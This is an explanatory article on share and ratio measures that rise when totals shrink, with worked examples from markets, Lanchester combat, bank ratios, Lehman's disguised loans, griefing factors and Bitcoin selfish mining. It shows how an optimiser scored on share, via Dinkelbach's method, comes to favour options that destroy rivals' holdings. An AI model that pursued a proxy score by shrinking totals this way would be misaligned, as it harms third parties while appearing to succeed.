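# Share and ratio measures of success that improve when the total shrinks

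## What share and ratio measures are, and how they can rise while everything shrinks

Share and ratio measures score an actor by comparing what it holds with its rivals' holdings, or with a base such as a bank's assets or a country's median income. Market share is the best-known example. Such a score can improve because the actor gains or because the denominator falls. If the denominator falls proportionally more than the actor's holdings, the score improves even when the actor, its rivals and the total have all shrunk.

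Suppose a firm sells 60 of the 100 units that people in its market buy each year. It then runs a campaign warning that most versions of the product are unsafe, and some people, including some of its own customers, stop buying the product altogether. A year later the firm sells 50 units and its rivals sell 30. Both the firm and its rivals have lost sales, and the market has shrunk by a fifth, but the firm's market share has risen from 60% to 62.5%. If its managers get bonuses for increasing market share, they will be rewarded for this result.

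Call the firm's own sales its own amount, A, and everything its rivals sell the rivals' amount, B. The total, T, is A plus B. The three usual ways of comparing A with B give different verdicts on the campaign:

| Measure | Formula | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own amount | A | 60 | 50 |
| Rivals' amount | B | 40 | 30 |
| Total | A + B | 100 | 80 |
| Share | A ÷ T | 60% | 62.5% |
| Ratio | A ÷ B | 1.5 | 1.67 |
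| Difference | A − B | 20 | 20 |

Share and ratio rose because the rivals lost a quarter of their sales while the firm lost only a sixth. With two parties, these two measures always rank outcomes the same way, since the ratio is the share divided by the remainder (0.625 divided by 0.375 after the campaign). The difference stayed at 20 because each side lost ten units. In other cases, the difference can rank outcomes in the opposite order from share and ratio.

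An absolute measure depends on A alone. By that standard the campaign failed, because A fell from 60 to 50. A relative measure is any score that falls when B rises, so share, ratio and difference are all relative. Game theorists distinguish the two kinds. *Coalition-Safe Equilibria with Virtual Payoffs* (2020), which models groups of participants under one controller, lists absolute rewards and relative rewards as separate goals such a group might have. It also warns that total rewards may be zero, in which case a share is undefined. When the total is just above zero, a share can still be as high as 100%, as it is for a firm that sells the only unit left in its market.

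People who set real targets move freely between these measures. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, as saying of winning that race that "the metric is market share". He suggested counting the tokens (small chunks of text) that each country's systems process, which would be hard to do for Chinese systems. MeriTalk's *Sacks Lays Out How US Can Win AI Race, Warns of Repercussions* reports that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, used two measures in one speech in June 2025. He wanted "a large compute differential" over China, which is a difference in computing power. He also said that the United States would have won if American technology made up 80 percent of the world's computing power in five years, which is a share. Neither man proposed shrinking anything, but 40 American units of computing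 power out of 50 worldwide would meet the share target just as well as 80 out of 100, even though the American lead over everyone else would be 30 units instead of 60.

### Shares of a total, and ratios to a base

Share and ratio measures fall into two families. In the first, the denominator includes rivals' holdings. Examples are market share, a side's share of the forces that survive a battle, and a miner's share of the blocks in Bitcoin. In the second, the denominator is a base other than rivals' holdings. Examples are the ratios of a bank's capital to its assets, profit to investment, and a household's income to the median.

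Market share rises in a shrinking market whenever the rivals lose a larger fraction of their sales than the firm loses of its own.

In a standard model of combat, the larger army's share of the surviving forces rises as the battle goes on and both armies shrink, even if neither side is aiming for that. Slavík and Švígler (2026), in *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields*, set out the classical version, which goes back to F. W. Lanchester in the First World War. Each side loses units at a rate proportional to the size of the enemy force. If the two sides fight equally well, the square of the larger force minus the square of the smaller stays constant. If they start with 60 and 40 units, that constant is 3,600 minus 1,600, or 2,000. By the time the weaker side is down to 20, the stronger side has about 49. Its share of the surviving forces has risen from 60% to 71%,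 while about 31 of the original 100 units have been lost. Slavík and Švígler treat enemy losses, own survivors and the ratio of enemy losses to own losses as separate objectives, and point out that the best way to distribute an army over several battlefields can depend on which objective the commander picks.

Bitcoin's public record of transactions grows in blocks, and computers called miners compete to add them for a reward. A group of miners can raise its share of the accepted blocks by keeping its discoveries secret for a while, then publishing them at a moment that makes the network discard blocks that others have found. Eyal and Sirer (2013) described this strategy in *Majority is not Enough*. They defined the group's revenue as the fraction of accepted blocks it can expect to have mined, and found that both sides waste work but the honest miners waste proportionally more. Sapirshtein,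 Sompolinsky and Zohar (2015) write in *Optimal Selfish Mining Strategies in Bitcoin* that their miner maximises "its share of the accepted blocks, rather than the absolute number". Bitcoin is not a pure case, because the system adjusts the difficulty of mining to keep blocks arriving at a steady rate. Sapirshtein and colleagues note that in the long run a higher share therefore also brings the miner more blocks in absolute terms.

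Measures in the second family don't require a rival. A bank can improve its ratio of capital to exposures (broadly, its assets) either by raising capital or by cutting the exposures, as the ECB's *Closing the blinds on banks’ window dressing* (2024) explains. Cutting exposures can raise the ratio even when the bank loses money by doing so. A bank with assets of 100 and capital of 4 has a ratio of 4%. If it sells loans worth 30 on its books for 29 and uses the cash to repay debt, it is left with assets of 70 and capital of 3. Its ratio rises to 4.3%, so by this measure it is safer, even though it has lost money and shrunk.

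Return on investment rises when a manager cuts investment by a larger fraction than profit falls. Prahalad and Hamel, in the *Harvard Business Review*, called this "denominator management" and wrote that managers whose pay depends on return on investment find it easier to cut investment and staff than to raise revenue. They add that firms that cut quickly in a downturn then take much longer to regain the lost skills when business recovers.

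A household's income rises relative to the median when the median falls faster than the household's income does. Official counts of relative poverty use a poverty line set at a fixed fraction of the current median. When the median falls, the line falls too, and some households can end up above it with less money than before.

Share and ratio measures differ in who is harmed when the total shrinks. When a firm shrinks its market, its rivals lose along with it, and so do buyers who go without. When a bank cuts its assets, the losers may be borrowers who appear nowhere in the ratio. Their losses are easier to overlook because no competitor is there to complain.

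### When the flaw does harm

Such a measure gives an actor a reason to cause a loss only if the score is relative (for a ratio to a base, this means it falls when the base grows), the actor can affect the denominator, and nothing else in the score protects the total. If any of these conditions fails, the reason to shrink the total goes away or at least weakens.

In the Lanchester model, an army that cares only about its share of the surviving forces has a reason to keep fighting a weaker enemy. An army that instead maximises the number of its own survivors does best by never fighting. Such an army may be useless for other reasons, but it has no motive to trade its own losses for larger enemy losses. When Slavík and Švígler studied this second goal, they had to require the army to commit every unit to some battlefield, because otherwise the trivial solution was to avoid all engagements.

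In Britain in 2010–11, relative poverty fell while absolute poverty rose. Median household income fell by 3.1% that year after inflation, the largest one-year drop since 1981, according to *Biggest one-year fall in middle incomes since 1981*, a press release from the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), a British research institute. Incomes fell across the whole distribution, but poorer households lost proportionally less than the household in the middle, so relative poverty, which is measured against the current median, went down. Absolute poverty, which uses a line that does not move with current incomes, went up. A government judged on relative poverty could therefore have reported progress, but not one judged on absolute poverty. The figures illustrate only the arithmetic. The IFS attributes the fall in incomes to rising inflation and the delayed effects of the recession, and nothing suggests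 that ministers lowered the median to improve a statistic. Still, a government can influence the median, but it cannot influence a line fixed in an earlier year.

The remaining condition is a matter of degree. *An Abstract Model of Historical Processes* (2016) describes agents who want both to dominate the others and to grow. The model scores dominance by squaring each agent's share of all power and dividing by the sum of everyone's squared shares. By that formula, the invented firm's dominance rises from 0.69 to 0.74 as the market shrinks, so the scare campaign improves this part of its score. The growth part falls because the firm sells less. A single number in the model sets the balance between the two parts. Agents become readier to use violence to reduce others' power when it favours dominance, but have to cooperate when it favours growth, because growth in the model depends on mutual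 goodwill. A small weight on growth might therefore do very little good. Sacks's speech loosely included a second term of this kind, since he asked for more power generation and more data centres as well as a high share, but he attached no weights.

### Real losses and paper ones

The subject here is real losses, such as lost sales, soldiers' deaths, and loans that a bank no longer makes. A share or ratio can also change because somebody redefines or disguises the denominator while the world stays the same. The two cases look the same on a chart, and one way to tell them apart is to ask whether anyone outside the calculation would notice the change.

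Antitrust cases show how redrawing a market changes a company's share of it. In *United States v. E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co* (1956), du Pont made almost 75% of the cellophane sold in the United States, but cellophane was less than 20% of all flexible packaging material, so du Pont had less than 15% of that wider market. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted the wider market and found no monopoly, though du Pont's sales were the same under either definition. A federal court did something similar for Meta in November 2025, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell explains. The Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, had said that Meta dominated a market made up of Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and the small network MeWe. The judge added TikTok and YouTube. The exact figures are redacted in the published decision, but Meta's share of the larger market was apparently below 33%. Both defendants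 argued for a wider market because they wanted a low share, whereas a company trying to impress investors would have good reason to argue for a narrower one.

Accounting can instead hide part of the total. *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010) describes how the investment bank Lehman Brothers did this before it collapsed in 2008. Lehman was under pressure to lower its leverage, which is roughly its assets divided by its capital. Shortly before the end of a quarter, it handed over securities worth at least $105 for every $100 of cash it received and promised to buy them back. This was in effect a loan, but Lehman recorded it as a sale, which took the securities off its balance sheet. It used the cash to pay off other debts, so its reported assets, debts and leverage ratio all fell. A few days into the new quarter, Lehman borrowed money to buy the securities back and returned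 them to its books. These transactions totalled $38.6 billion, $49.1 billion and $50.38 billion at three successive quarter-ends. Martin Kelly, Lehman's former global financial controller, told Valukas, the court-appointed examiner, that "there was no substance to the transactions".

Lehman could have actually shrunk by selling property assets and risky mortgage loans, but an internal document from early 2007 warned that leaving those positions before the quarter ended would bring large losses. Like the invented bank above, Lehman would have given up capital to get a better ratio. It chose to shrink only on paper largely to avoid those losses.

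European banks cut back their repos, which are short-term loans secured on financial assets, at the end of the year and expand them again soon afterwards. The ECB reports that these year-end falls sometimes exceed 20% of the third-quarter volume. It says customer demand may also fall in late December, but that many studies attribute much of the drop to banks tidying their figures. Unlike Lehman's disguised loans, these are real reductions, but they are mostly reversed within days, and the ECB worries that they disturb financial markets. They can also put other banks at a disadvantage. Regulators set extra capital requirements for the largest banks by comparing them with one another, so a bank that shrinks for the reporting date can leave a competitor that doesn't with a requirement too high for its actual risk.

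## Which losses each measure rewards: share, ratio and difference compared

Whether a loss improves a relative score depends on how the two sides divide it. Suppose the actor loses *a* of its A units while its rivals lose *b* of their B units. (If *a* or *b* is negative, that side has gained.) The actor's share goes from A/(A + B) to (A − *a*)/(A + B − *a* − *b*). After multiplying out and cancelling, the new share is larger than the old one exactly when A × *b* is greater than B × *a*, which is the same as:

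*a*/A < *b*/B

If the actor's amount, A, falls by *a* and the other party's amount, B, falls by *b*, the actor's share and the ratio A/B both rise when the actor loses a smaller fraction of its amount than the other party does. The difference, A − B, changes by *b* − *a*, so it rises whenever *a* is less than *b*. The absolute measure, A, changes by −*a*, so it rises only if *a* is negative, meaning the actor has gained. None of these conditions includes the total loss, *a* + *b*.

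The table compares share, ratio and difference for two losses, both starting from 60 against 40. In the first, each side loses 10 units, as in the scare campaign. In the second, each side loses half its units.

| | Start | Each loses 10 | Each loses half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amounts | 60 and 40 | 50 and 30 | 30 and 20 |
| Leader's share | 60% | 62.5% | 60% |
| Laggard's share | 40% | 37.5% | 40% |
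| Leader's difference | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Laggard's difference | −20 | −20 | −10 |

If both sides lose the same amount, the leader's share rises but the difference between them stays the same. If both lose half of what they have, their shares stay the same but the laggard's deficit halves. Scoring by share therefore gives leaders a stronger reason than laggards to cause losses, and scoring by difference does the reverse.

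Either party can gain under either measure if its own loss is small enough relative to the other's. The two measures disagree only when that relative loss is larger. Suppose the leader starts with 60 units and the laggard with 40. If the leader loses 14 units and the laggard loses 10, the leader's share rises slightly to 60.5%, although its lead shrinks from 20 to 16. If instead the laggard loses 19 units and the leader loses 20, the laggard's difference improves from −20 to −19, but its share drops from 40% to 34%, and 39 of the original 100 units are gone. When the two sides start level, the conditions for a gain are the same under both measures, so they agree about every loss. Anyone choosing between a difference and a ratio, as in a 1975 model of nuclear exchange, therefore needs to know who is ahead.

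### The break-even price

The break-even loss is the number of its own units that an actor can give up to remove one rival unit and keep the same score. If an actor with A units loses *a* and a rival with B units loses *b*, the actor's share stays the same when *a*/A equals *b*/B, so its break-even loss is A/B. The leader with 60 can therefore give up to 1.5 units for each unit its rival loses, while the laggard with 40 can give up only two thirds of a unit. The break-even loss is 1 for difference, whoever is ahead, and zero for the absolute measure.

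The break-even loss, the most a leader can lose per rival unit destroyed without its share falling, also changes. If the leader loses exactly 1.5 units for each one it destroys, the ratio stays at 1.5 and so does the break-even loss. If it loses fewer, its ratio improves, and it can then accept a larger loss for the next unit. Suppose it always trades one for one. The amounts go from 60 and 40 to 50 and 30, then 40 and 20, then 30 and 10, and the break-even loss rises from 1.5 to 1.67, 2 and 3. At 21 against 1, the leader could lose almost everything it has left to remove the last rival unit, and its share would still rise. If the laggard also cares about share, the loss it can accept in order to retaliate shrinks as these trades continue.

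Blockchain researchers have a closely related concept, the griefing factor. Buterin (2018), in *Discouragement Attacks*, says that a system has a griefing factor of N if an attacker can sacrifice $1 to make the other participants lose $N. The term comes from video games, where "griefing" means playing to spoil the game for others. *An analysis of griefs and griefing factors* gives an example in which Alice can stop Bob from earning $2 by passing up $1, so her griefing factor is 2. Baloochestani and Jehl (2025), in *Balancing incentives in committee-based blockchains*, also measure the attacker's cost and the victim's loss together. They argue that earlier work focused on whether attacks were profitable and often neglected the harm, which can be large even when the attacker gains nothing.

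The griefing factor describes an opportunity, while the break-even price describes how willing an actor is to take it. An actor gains from any opportunity whose griefing factor is greater than 1 divided by the actor's break-even price. When the amounts are 60 and 40, this threshold is 0.67 for the leader and 1.5 for the laggard if the score is share, and 1 for both if the score is difference. *An analysis of griefs and griefing factors* assigns each player a fixed minimum factor at which that player will act, much like a measure of how nasty the player is. An actor scored on share has such a minimum without being nasty at all, and it changes as the amounts change.

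Ordinary competition can let competitors harm a rival at very little loss to themselves. In *From Griefing to Stability in Blockchain Mining Economies*, Cheung, Leonardos and colleagues (2021) model miners who divide a fixed revenue in proportion to the computing power they pay for. Take two miners with equal costs and a revenue of 100. If each spends 25, each receives 50 and keeps 25, and neither can earn more by changing its own spending. If one raises its spending to 30, it receives 54.5 and keeps 24.5, while the other receives 45.5 and keeps 20.5. The first miner has given up about 0.45 of profit to reduce its rival's by about 4.5, a griefing factor of 10. A small move away from the first miner's profit-maximising spending barely changes its own profit, but it reduces the rival's profit straight away. Cheung and colleagues prove that miners in their model always have such an opportunity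 when each is maximising its own profit. They offer this as one explanation for why miners spend so much on computing power.

A designer can't always remove these opportunities with penalties. Suppose a message fails to arrive and nobody else can tell whether the sender never sent it or the receiver ignored it, which Buterin calls speaker–listener equivalence. The system must then impose the same fines in both cases. If it fines the sender $1 and the receiver $2, the griefing factor is 2 when the sender causes the failure and one half when the receiver does. The two factors are always reciprocals, so at least one is 1 or more. Fines in proportion to holdings would leave both shares unchanged, and equal fines would leave both differences unchanged. But no fines can lower both sides' relative scores, because whatever lowers one side's share raises the other's.

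### Destroying a unit and producing one

For small changes, an actor's share rises by B/T² for each unit it gains and falls by A/T² for each unit its rival gains. The table shows the value of each kind of change when the leader has 60 units and the laggard has 40.

| Measure | One more own unit | One fewer rival unit | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own amount | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference | +1 | +1 | 1 |
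| Share, for the leader | +0.4 points | +0.6 points | 1.5 |
| Share, for the laggard | +0.6 points | +0.4 points | 0.67 |

If a leader has 60 units and its rival has 40, destroying one of the rival's units raises the leader's share by about 50% more than producing one of its own. At 90 against 10, destroying a unit adds 0.9 percentage points and producing one adds 0.1. The leader's new units also increase the total, so the further ahead it is, the less each one adds to its share. The laggard gains more share by producing a unit than by destroying one of the leader's.

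The same slopes appear in the economic theory of contests, which studies people who spend resources to win a prize. Corchón's *The theory of contests* surveys the basic model, in which a contestant's chance of winning equals its share of all the effort. An extra unit of effort therefore adds more to the chances of whoever has spent less. Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989) proposes an alternative in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two efforts, through an S-shaped curve. In that model, an extra unit is worth the same to both sides, whoever is ahead. Here A and B are what the parties hold, not effort they spend, but the same arithmetic applies.

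The slopes leave out the effort it takes to produce or destroy a unit. If producing a unit takes the laggard three times as much effort as destroying one, the effort needed to destroy one unit gains it 0.4 points, while the same effort spent on production gains 0.2. It will then choose destruction, even though producing a unit gains it more points than destroying one. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) describes a similar model, in which less able contestants get less out of honest effort and so turn to sabotage. Data from German professional football fitted that model.

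Other evidence in their survey is mixed. At judo world championships, lower-ranked fighters used penalised moves that hinder the opponent more often, and higher-ranked fighters were more often the targets. But in Spanish football, teams that were winning became more likely to sabotage and to have a player sent off after the league raised the reward for a win from two points to three. Neither sport tests the leader–laggard result well, because both reward winning rather than a share or a margin. Sabotage outside sport is also hard to observe, since people rarely record it.

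Some rewards depend on both a share and the total. Beviá and Corchón (2006), in *Rational sabotage in cooperative production*, consider members of a cooperative who divide what they produce together and can sabotage one another. Sabotage raises the saboteur's relative contribution but leaves less to divide. In the simplest case, output equals the sum of the contributions, T, and a member who contributes A receives A/T of it. That member takes home A whatever the others contribute, so sabotaging them brings no gain. Sabotage can benefit the saboteur if contributors get in each other's way, because output per unit contributed may then rise when others contribute less. Beviá and Corchón find that, other things equal, systems that reward relative contribution more strongly give members more reason to sabotage one another than egalitarian systems do.

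### Shrinking first and gaining later

An equal-proportion loss doesn't change the score of an actor measured by share, but it makes a later gain of a given size raise that score by more. Suppose two parties hold 50 each and one of them later gains 10. Its share rises to 60 out of 110, or 54.5%. If a loss first cuts both parties to 5, the same gain of 10 gives it 15 out of 20, or 75%. Its share then rises by 25 percentage points instead of 4.5, about five and a half times as much.

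An actor that expects such a gain might accept a lower share for a while. If the first step leaves it with 4 units against 6, its share falls to 40%, but a gain of 10 then raises it to 70%, well above 54.5%. A score taken right after the first step would discourage that step, while a score taken at the end would encourage it.

A smaller total helps the actor only if the later gain is a fixed number of units and goes to the actor rather than its rival. If the actor instead grows by 20%, it goes from 50 to 60 in the large market or from 5 to 6 in the small one, and its share is 54.5% either way. If its rival gets the 10 units, the actor ends with 45.5% of the large market but only 25% of the small one. Shrinking the total makes a fixed gain by either side change the shares more, so it appeals most to an actor that knows it will be the one to gain.

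Difference doesn't create this incentive. The gain of 10 produces a lead of 10 whether the parties start with 50 each or 5 each.

Logarithms explain the contrast. The logarithm of A/B is the logarithm of A minus the logarithm of B, so a ratio is also a difference, measured in doublings instead of units. Halving both sides takes one doubling from each, so the ratio stays the same. A fixed gain counts for more when there is less to start with. Going from 5 to 15 is more than one and a half doublings, while going from 50 to 60 is about a quarter of one. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), which models how people learn what others value, makes the same point about the payoffs from two options. If the model uses ratios of payoffs instead of differences, a given gap matters less as the payoffs grow. In the simplest version of its formula, a payoff of 2 against 1 scores 0.17, while 5 against 4 scores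 0.06.

Buterin describes a related two-step plan. In the blockchain systems he considers, participants called validators put down deposits and earn rewards for confirming transactions. An attacker first makes validating unprofitable for the others, at some cost to itself, until many leave. It may then earn more, because fewer validators share the rewards, or it may find it much cheaper to overpower the ones that remain. This attacker wants profit or control and needn't care about its share as such, but it too benefits from having fewer competitors in the second step.

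There are good reasons to want a measure that ignores scale. Corchón objects to contest formulas based on differences because their results can change when spending is in cents instead of dollars. A share is the same in either currency unit. But a share also stays the same when a fire destroys nine tenths of everything, because that divides every number by 10, just as converting dollars to cents multiplies every number by 100. Inequality researchers face a similar choice. As *Linear Inequality Concepts and Social Welfare* explains, relative inequality stays the same when all incomes change by the same proportion, and absolute inequality stays the same when everyone receives the same extra amount. Most researchers prefer the relative kind, although the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm proposed "centrist" measures in the 1970s as another option.

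### Limits and averages

An actor's share reaches its maximum of 100% when its rivals have nothing and it has something. Growing or shrinking then doesn't change its score, as long as it still has something. A difference has no upper limit, and when the rivals have nothing it equals the actor's own amount, A, so it works like an absolute measure and rewards only growth.

Suppose the leader has 60 units and could destroy its rival's 40 by giving up 55 of its own. It would be left with 5 units and a share of 100%. The difference between them would fall from 20 to 5, so an actor scored on difference would refuse.

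An actor that operates in several markets can combine its shares in two common ways. Say a firm sells 30 of the 100 units in a city and 9 of the 10 units in a village. Averaging its shares of 30% and 90% gives 60%, while pooling its sales first gives 39 out of 110, or about 35%. The documentation for scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, describes the same choice for scoring a classifier in *sklearn.metrics.precision_score*. The function can calculate a ratio for each category and average the ratios, or add up the counts and calculate one ratio.

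The two methods reward different losses. If everyone's sales in the city fall by nine tenths, the firm sells 3 out of 10 there. Its average share is still 60%, but its pooled share rises from 35% to 60% because the market where it was weak now counts for less, even though the firm has lost 27 of its 39 sales. Pooled share can therefore rise when all sellers in a market lose the same proportion of their sales, if the firm is weak in that market.

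Averaging the shares avoids that but gives the village as much weight as the city. Taking one sale from a rival adds 5 points to the average in the village and half a point in the city. A firm scored this way has a reason to compete for tiny markets, and to shrink its markets before competing for them. The same distinction arises when luck affects the outcome, because the average share over many trials generally differs from the average amount divided by the average total. This also makes it harder to find a strategy that maximises the average share.

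### When nothing is left

If both sides lose everything, share becomes 0/0, and whoever defines the measure has to choose a score for that case. *Coalition-Safe Equilibria with Virtual Payoffs* sets it to zero. In the contest models that Corchón surveys, each of *n* contestants gets 1/*n* when nobody makes any effort, so two contestants get 50% each. Scikit-learn lets the user choose 0 or 1, or leave the case out.

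The score assigned when the total is zero matters to an actor that can destroy everything. A score of zero gives it a reason to avoid total ruin, but it can still score 100% by keeping one unit and leaving the others none. If the assigned score is 50%, an actor with a 40% share gains ten percentage points by destroying everything. If it is 100%, any actor with a smaller share gains by doing so. Scikit-learn's function measures precision, the fraction of a classifier's positive predictions that are correct, so choosing 1 would give perfect precision to a classifier that never makes a positive prediction. If rounds that end in total ruin are left out of the average, an actor with a poor share in one round could improve its average by ruining that round completely.

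No value assigned at zero makes the score change smoothly near zero. If 60 against 40 shrinks in proportion, the leader's share stays at 60%, and if 90 against 10 does, it stays at 90%, so a single value at zero can't match both. Corchón gives the general result that a measure that ignores scale and is also continuous at zero has to be constant everywhere, which makes it useless as a score. Hirshleifer points out that when neither side in a contest has spent anything, the smallest possible effort lifts a side from 50% to 100% under the share formula, so it always has a reason to break the peace.

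When both sides are at zero, the difference is zero, so nobody has to choose a value. That is still an improvement for the side that was behind, which started at −20.

### More than two parties

With many rivals, B is their combined total, and the break-even loss for share is still A/B units for each unit the rivals lose. If ten firms are the same size, A/B is one ninth for each, so a firm that gives up a unit gains share only if its rivals together lose more than nine. A small actor therefore has little reason to accept losses in order to damage its rivals. But having many rivals doesn't by itself restrain a large actor. A firm with 60% of the market breaks even at 1.5 units lost for each unit its rivals lose, whether it has one competitor or forty.

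Under the difference measure, how much an actor can lose without lowering its score depends on how it counts its rivals' holdings. If it subtracts their combined holdings from its own, it can lose up to one unit for each unit its rivals lose in total. If it subtracts their average, a firm with nine rivals can lose at most one ninth of a unit for each unit they lose in total.

An actor that damages one rival also helps the other rivals. Suppose three firms sell 40, 30 and 30 units. The largest gives up 5 units to destroy 10 of the second firm's, leaving 35, 20 and 30. Its share rises from 40% to 41.2%. The third firm gives up nothing, and its share rises from 30% to 35.3%. Each firm would therefore prefer that another did the sabotage. Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, calls sabotage a "small number" phenomenon for this reason. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the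 Pattern of International Cooperation*, reaches the related conclusion that states' concern about doing better than one another impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more than two.

This protection is weaker against damage that hits every rival at once. Suppose ten firms sell 10 units each, and one of them starts a scare that reduces its own sales by 4 units and each rival's by 5. It now sells 6 of the 51 units sold, so its share has risen from 10% to 11.8%. No rival gained share as a bystander, because the scare hurt them all. Extra spending by miners in Cheung and colleagues' model also does this kind of damage, since it cuts every other miner's revenue. They find that griefing becomes irrelevant in a network so large that no single miner can noticeably affect the total, but note that mining power is currently concentrated in relatively few hands.

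## How an optimiser pursues a share: the method and the case of Bitcoin mining

An optimiser is any person or program that searches a set of options for the one with the highest score. If the score is a share, the optimiser can't just add up the value of each unit, because that value depends on the rest of the total. The usual solution is to replace the share with a weighted sum of the actor's own amount and its rivals' amount. The ratio of the weights also determines how many of the actor's units the optimiser will give up to make its rivals lose one.

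### Turning a ratio into a sum

W. Dinkelbach published the method in 1967, in *On Nonlinear Fractional Programming*, and related it to earlier work by Isbell and Marlow, whose 1956 paper bore the title "Attrition games". To maximise a ratio N/D, where D is always positive:

1. Guess a value, λ, for the best possible ratio.
2. Find the option with the highest N − λD.
3. If that highest value is zero, stop, because λ is the best ratio. Otherwise, make λ equal to N/D for the option just found, and go back to step 2.

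An option scores above zero in step 2 exactly when its ratio is higher than the guess, λ. A positive result therefore means that the best ratio is higher than λ, zero means that it equals λ, and a negative result means that it is lower. *Algorithms for Quadratic Fractional Programming Problems* (Ibaraki, Ishii and colleagues, 1976) credits this theorem to Jagannathan and Dinkelbach.

The method is fast. *Accelerated Dinkelbach method* (2025) describes it as a version of Newton's method for finding where a function crosses zero, and *Fractional Programming. II, On Dinkelbach's Algorithm* proves that it closes in on the answer at an accelerating rate. But step 2 has to find the best option overall, and *Energy Efficiency in Secure Multi-Antenna Systems* (2015) notes that for some problems nobody knows an efficient way to do that.

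For a share, N is the actor's own amount, A, and D is the total, A + B. The score in step 2 becomes A − λ(A + B), which is the same as:

(1 − λ)A − λB

The rivals' amount now has an explicit negative weight. Take a firm with four options, and start with λ at zero:

| Option | Own sales | Rivals' sales | Share | Score at λ = 0 | λ = 0.538 | λ = 0.625 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand | 70 | 60 | 53.8% | **70** | 0 | −11.3 | −34 |
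| Do nothing | 60 | 40 | 60% | 60 | 6.2 | −2.5 | −20 |
| Mild scare | 50 | 30 | 62.5% | 50 | **6.9** | 0 | −14 |
| Severe scare | 20 | 5 | 80% | 20 | 6.5 | **4.4** | **0** |

When λ is zero, only the firm's own sales count, so expanding scores highest. That would give the firm a share of 0.538, which becomes the next λ. The mild scare now scores highest, with a share of 0.625. When λ rises to 0.625, the severe scare scores highest, with a share of 0.8. When λ is 0.8, no option scores above zero, so the search ends. Over the search, the firm's planned sales fall from 70 to 20 and the market from 130 to 25.

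The weight on a rival's sale, relative to one of the firm's own, is λ divided by 1 − λ. It rises from 0 to 1.17, then 1.67, then 4. After each step it equals A/B for the option just chosen, which is the number of its own sales the firm could give up to remove one rival sale without changing its share. The weight therefore grows as the search finds higher shares. An actor scored on the difference in sales has λ fixed at one half, however well it does, so it would turn down the severe scare, which cuts its lead from 20 to 15.

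An optimiser can reach the same result without using Dinkelbach's method. If it finds the highest available share by trial and error, and that share is 80%, it has found the same option as an optimiser told to maximise 0.2A − 0.8B. It can therefore act against rivals without anyone adding a penalty for rivals' gains to the score.

### How Bitcoin mining works

Bitcoin is a digital currency without a central bookkeeper. Computers around the world hold copies of its ledger, and each block in the ledger identifies the one before it, so the blocks form a chain.

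To add a block, a computer has to solve a puzzle. It feeds the block's contents into a scrambling function repeatedly, with small changes, until the output falls below a set threshold. Only trial and error works, so a miner's chance of finding the next block equals its share of all the computing power used for mining. The finder receives new bitcoins and the fees from the transactions in the block. A small miner could wait years to find a block, so most miners join pools and split the rewards.

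Sometimes two miners extend the same block at nearly the same time, and the chain forks. Miners are supposed to work on the longest branch they know of or, in a tie, the one they heard about first. Once one branch gets ahead, the blocks on the other become "orphans", which drop out of the ledger and earn nothing.

Bitcoin's software is designed to add one block to the chain every ten minutes. After every 2,016 blocks, which should take two weeks, it checks how long they took and makes the puzzle easier or harder to correct the pace. It counts only blocks in the chain, so it responds to a large number of orphans (valid blocks left out of the chain) in the same way as to a loss of computing power.

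### Selfish mining

An honest miner publishes a block as soon as it finds one. In Eyal and Sirer's strategy, a pool keeps the block secret and starts work on the next, while everyone else works from a chain that is already out of date. The pool's next move depends on how far its secret branch is ahead:

| Pool's lead | If the pool finds the next block | If the others find it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It hides the block, and its lead becomes 1 | The pool accepts their block, and they earn 1 |
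| 1 | Its lead becomes 2 | The pool publishes its block, which creates a tie |
| Tie | It publishes at once and earns 2 | They earn 2 if they extended their own branch; each side earns 1 if they extended the pool's |
| 2 | Its lead becomes 3 | The pool publishes everything and earns 2; their block is an orphan |
| 3 or more | Its lead grows by 1 | Its lead shrinks by 1 and it secures 1 block; theirs will be an orphan |

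The pool risks its own work only in a tie. At longer leads, whatever the others find is wasted.

Let α be the pool's fraction of all computing power, and let γ be the fraction of the other miners' power that works on the pool's branch during a tie. The pool finds the next block with probability α and the others find it with probability 1 − α. From these probabilities, Eyal and Sirer calculate how often each state occurs in the long run. A lead of 1 has the frequency

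p₁ = (α − 2α²) / (2α³ − 4α² + 1)

A lead of 0 has frequency p₁/α, and a tie has (1 − α)p₁. Each lead from 2 upwards is α/(1 − α) times as common as the lead one below it. Multiplying each state's frequency by the chance of each event and the blocks earned gives the accepted blocks per block found:

- Pool: 2α·p(tie) + γ(1 − α)·p(tie) + 2(1 − α)·p₂ + (1 − α)·p(3 or more)
- Others: γ(1 − α)·p(tie) + 2(1 − γ)(1 − α)·p(tie) + (1 − α)·p₀

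The pool's share is the first line divided by the sum of both, which simplifies to:

[α(1 − α)²(4α + γ(1 − 2α)) − α³] / [1 − α(1 + (2 − α)α)]

Eyal and Sirer also simulated 1,000 equal miners, some of them in a selfish pool, and the results matched the formula.

### A pool with 40% of the computing power

A pool with 40% of the mining power and no advantage in ties (α = 0.4, γ = 0) has no secret branch 41% of the time. It leads by one block 16% of the time, is tied 10%, leads by two blocks 11% and leads by more than two 22%.

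Out of every 1,000 blocks that miners find, an honest pool of this size would get 400 into the chain and the other miners would get 600. With selfish mining, the pool gets 341 and the others get 364. The total falls from 1,000 to 705, but the pool's share rises from 40% to 48.4%. The simplified formula gives the same share.

The pool has lost 59 blocks and the others 236, or four for each one the pool lost. If a miner with 40% of the power is judged by its share, it gains whenever the others lose more than 1.5 blocks for each one it loses. When the pool wins no ties, the formulas imply that the others lose 2α/(1 − 2α) blocks for each one the pool loses. This ratio is the attack's griefing factor, and it rises steeply with the pool's size. A pool with 30% of the power destroys only 1.5 of the others' blocks for each one it loses, but it needs to destroy more than 2.33 to raise its share, so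 it does better to mine honestly. At exactly one third, each side loses 23.5% of its blocks and the shares don't change.

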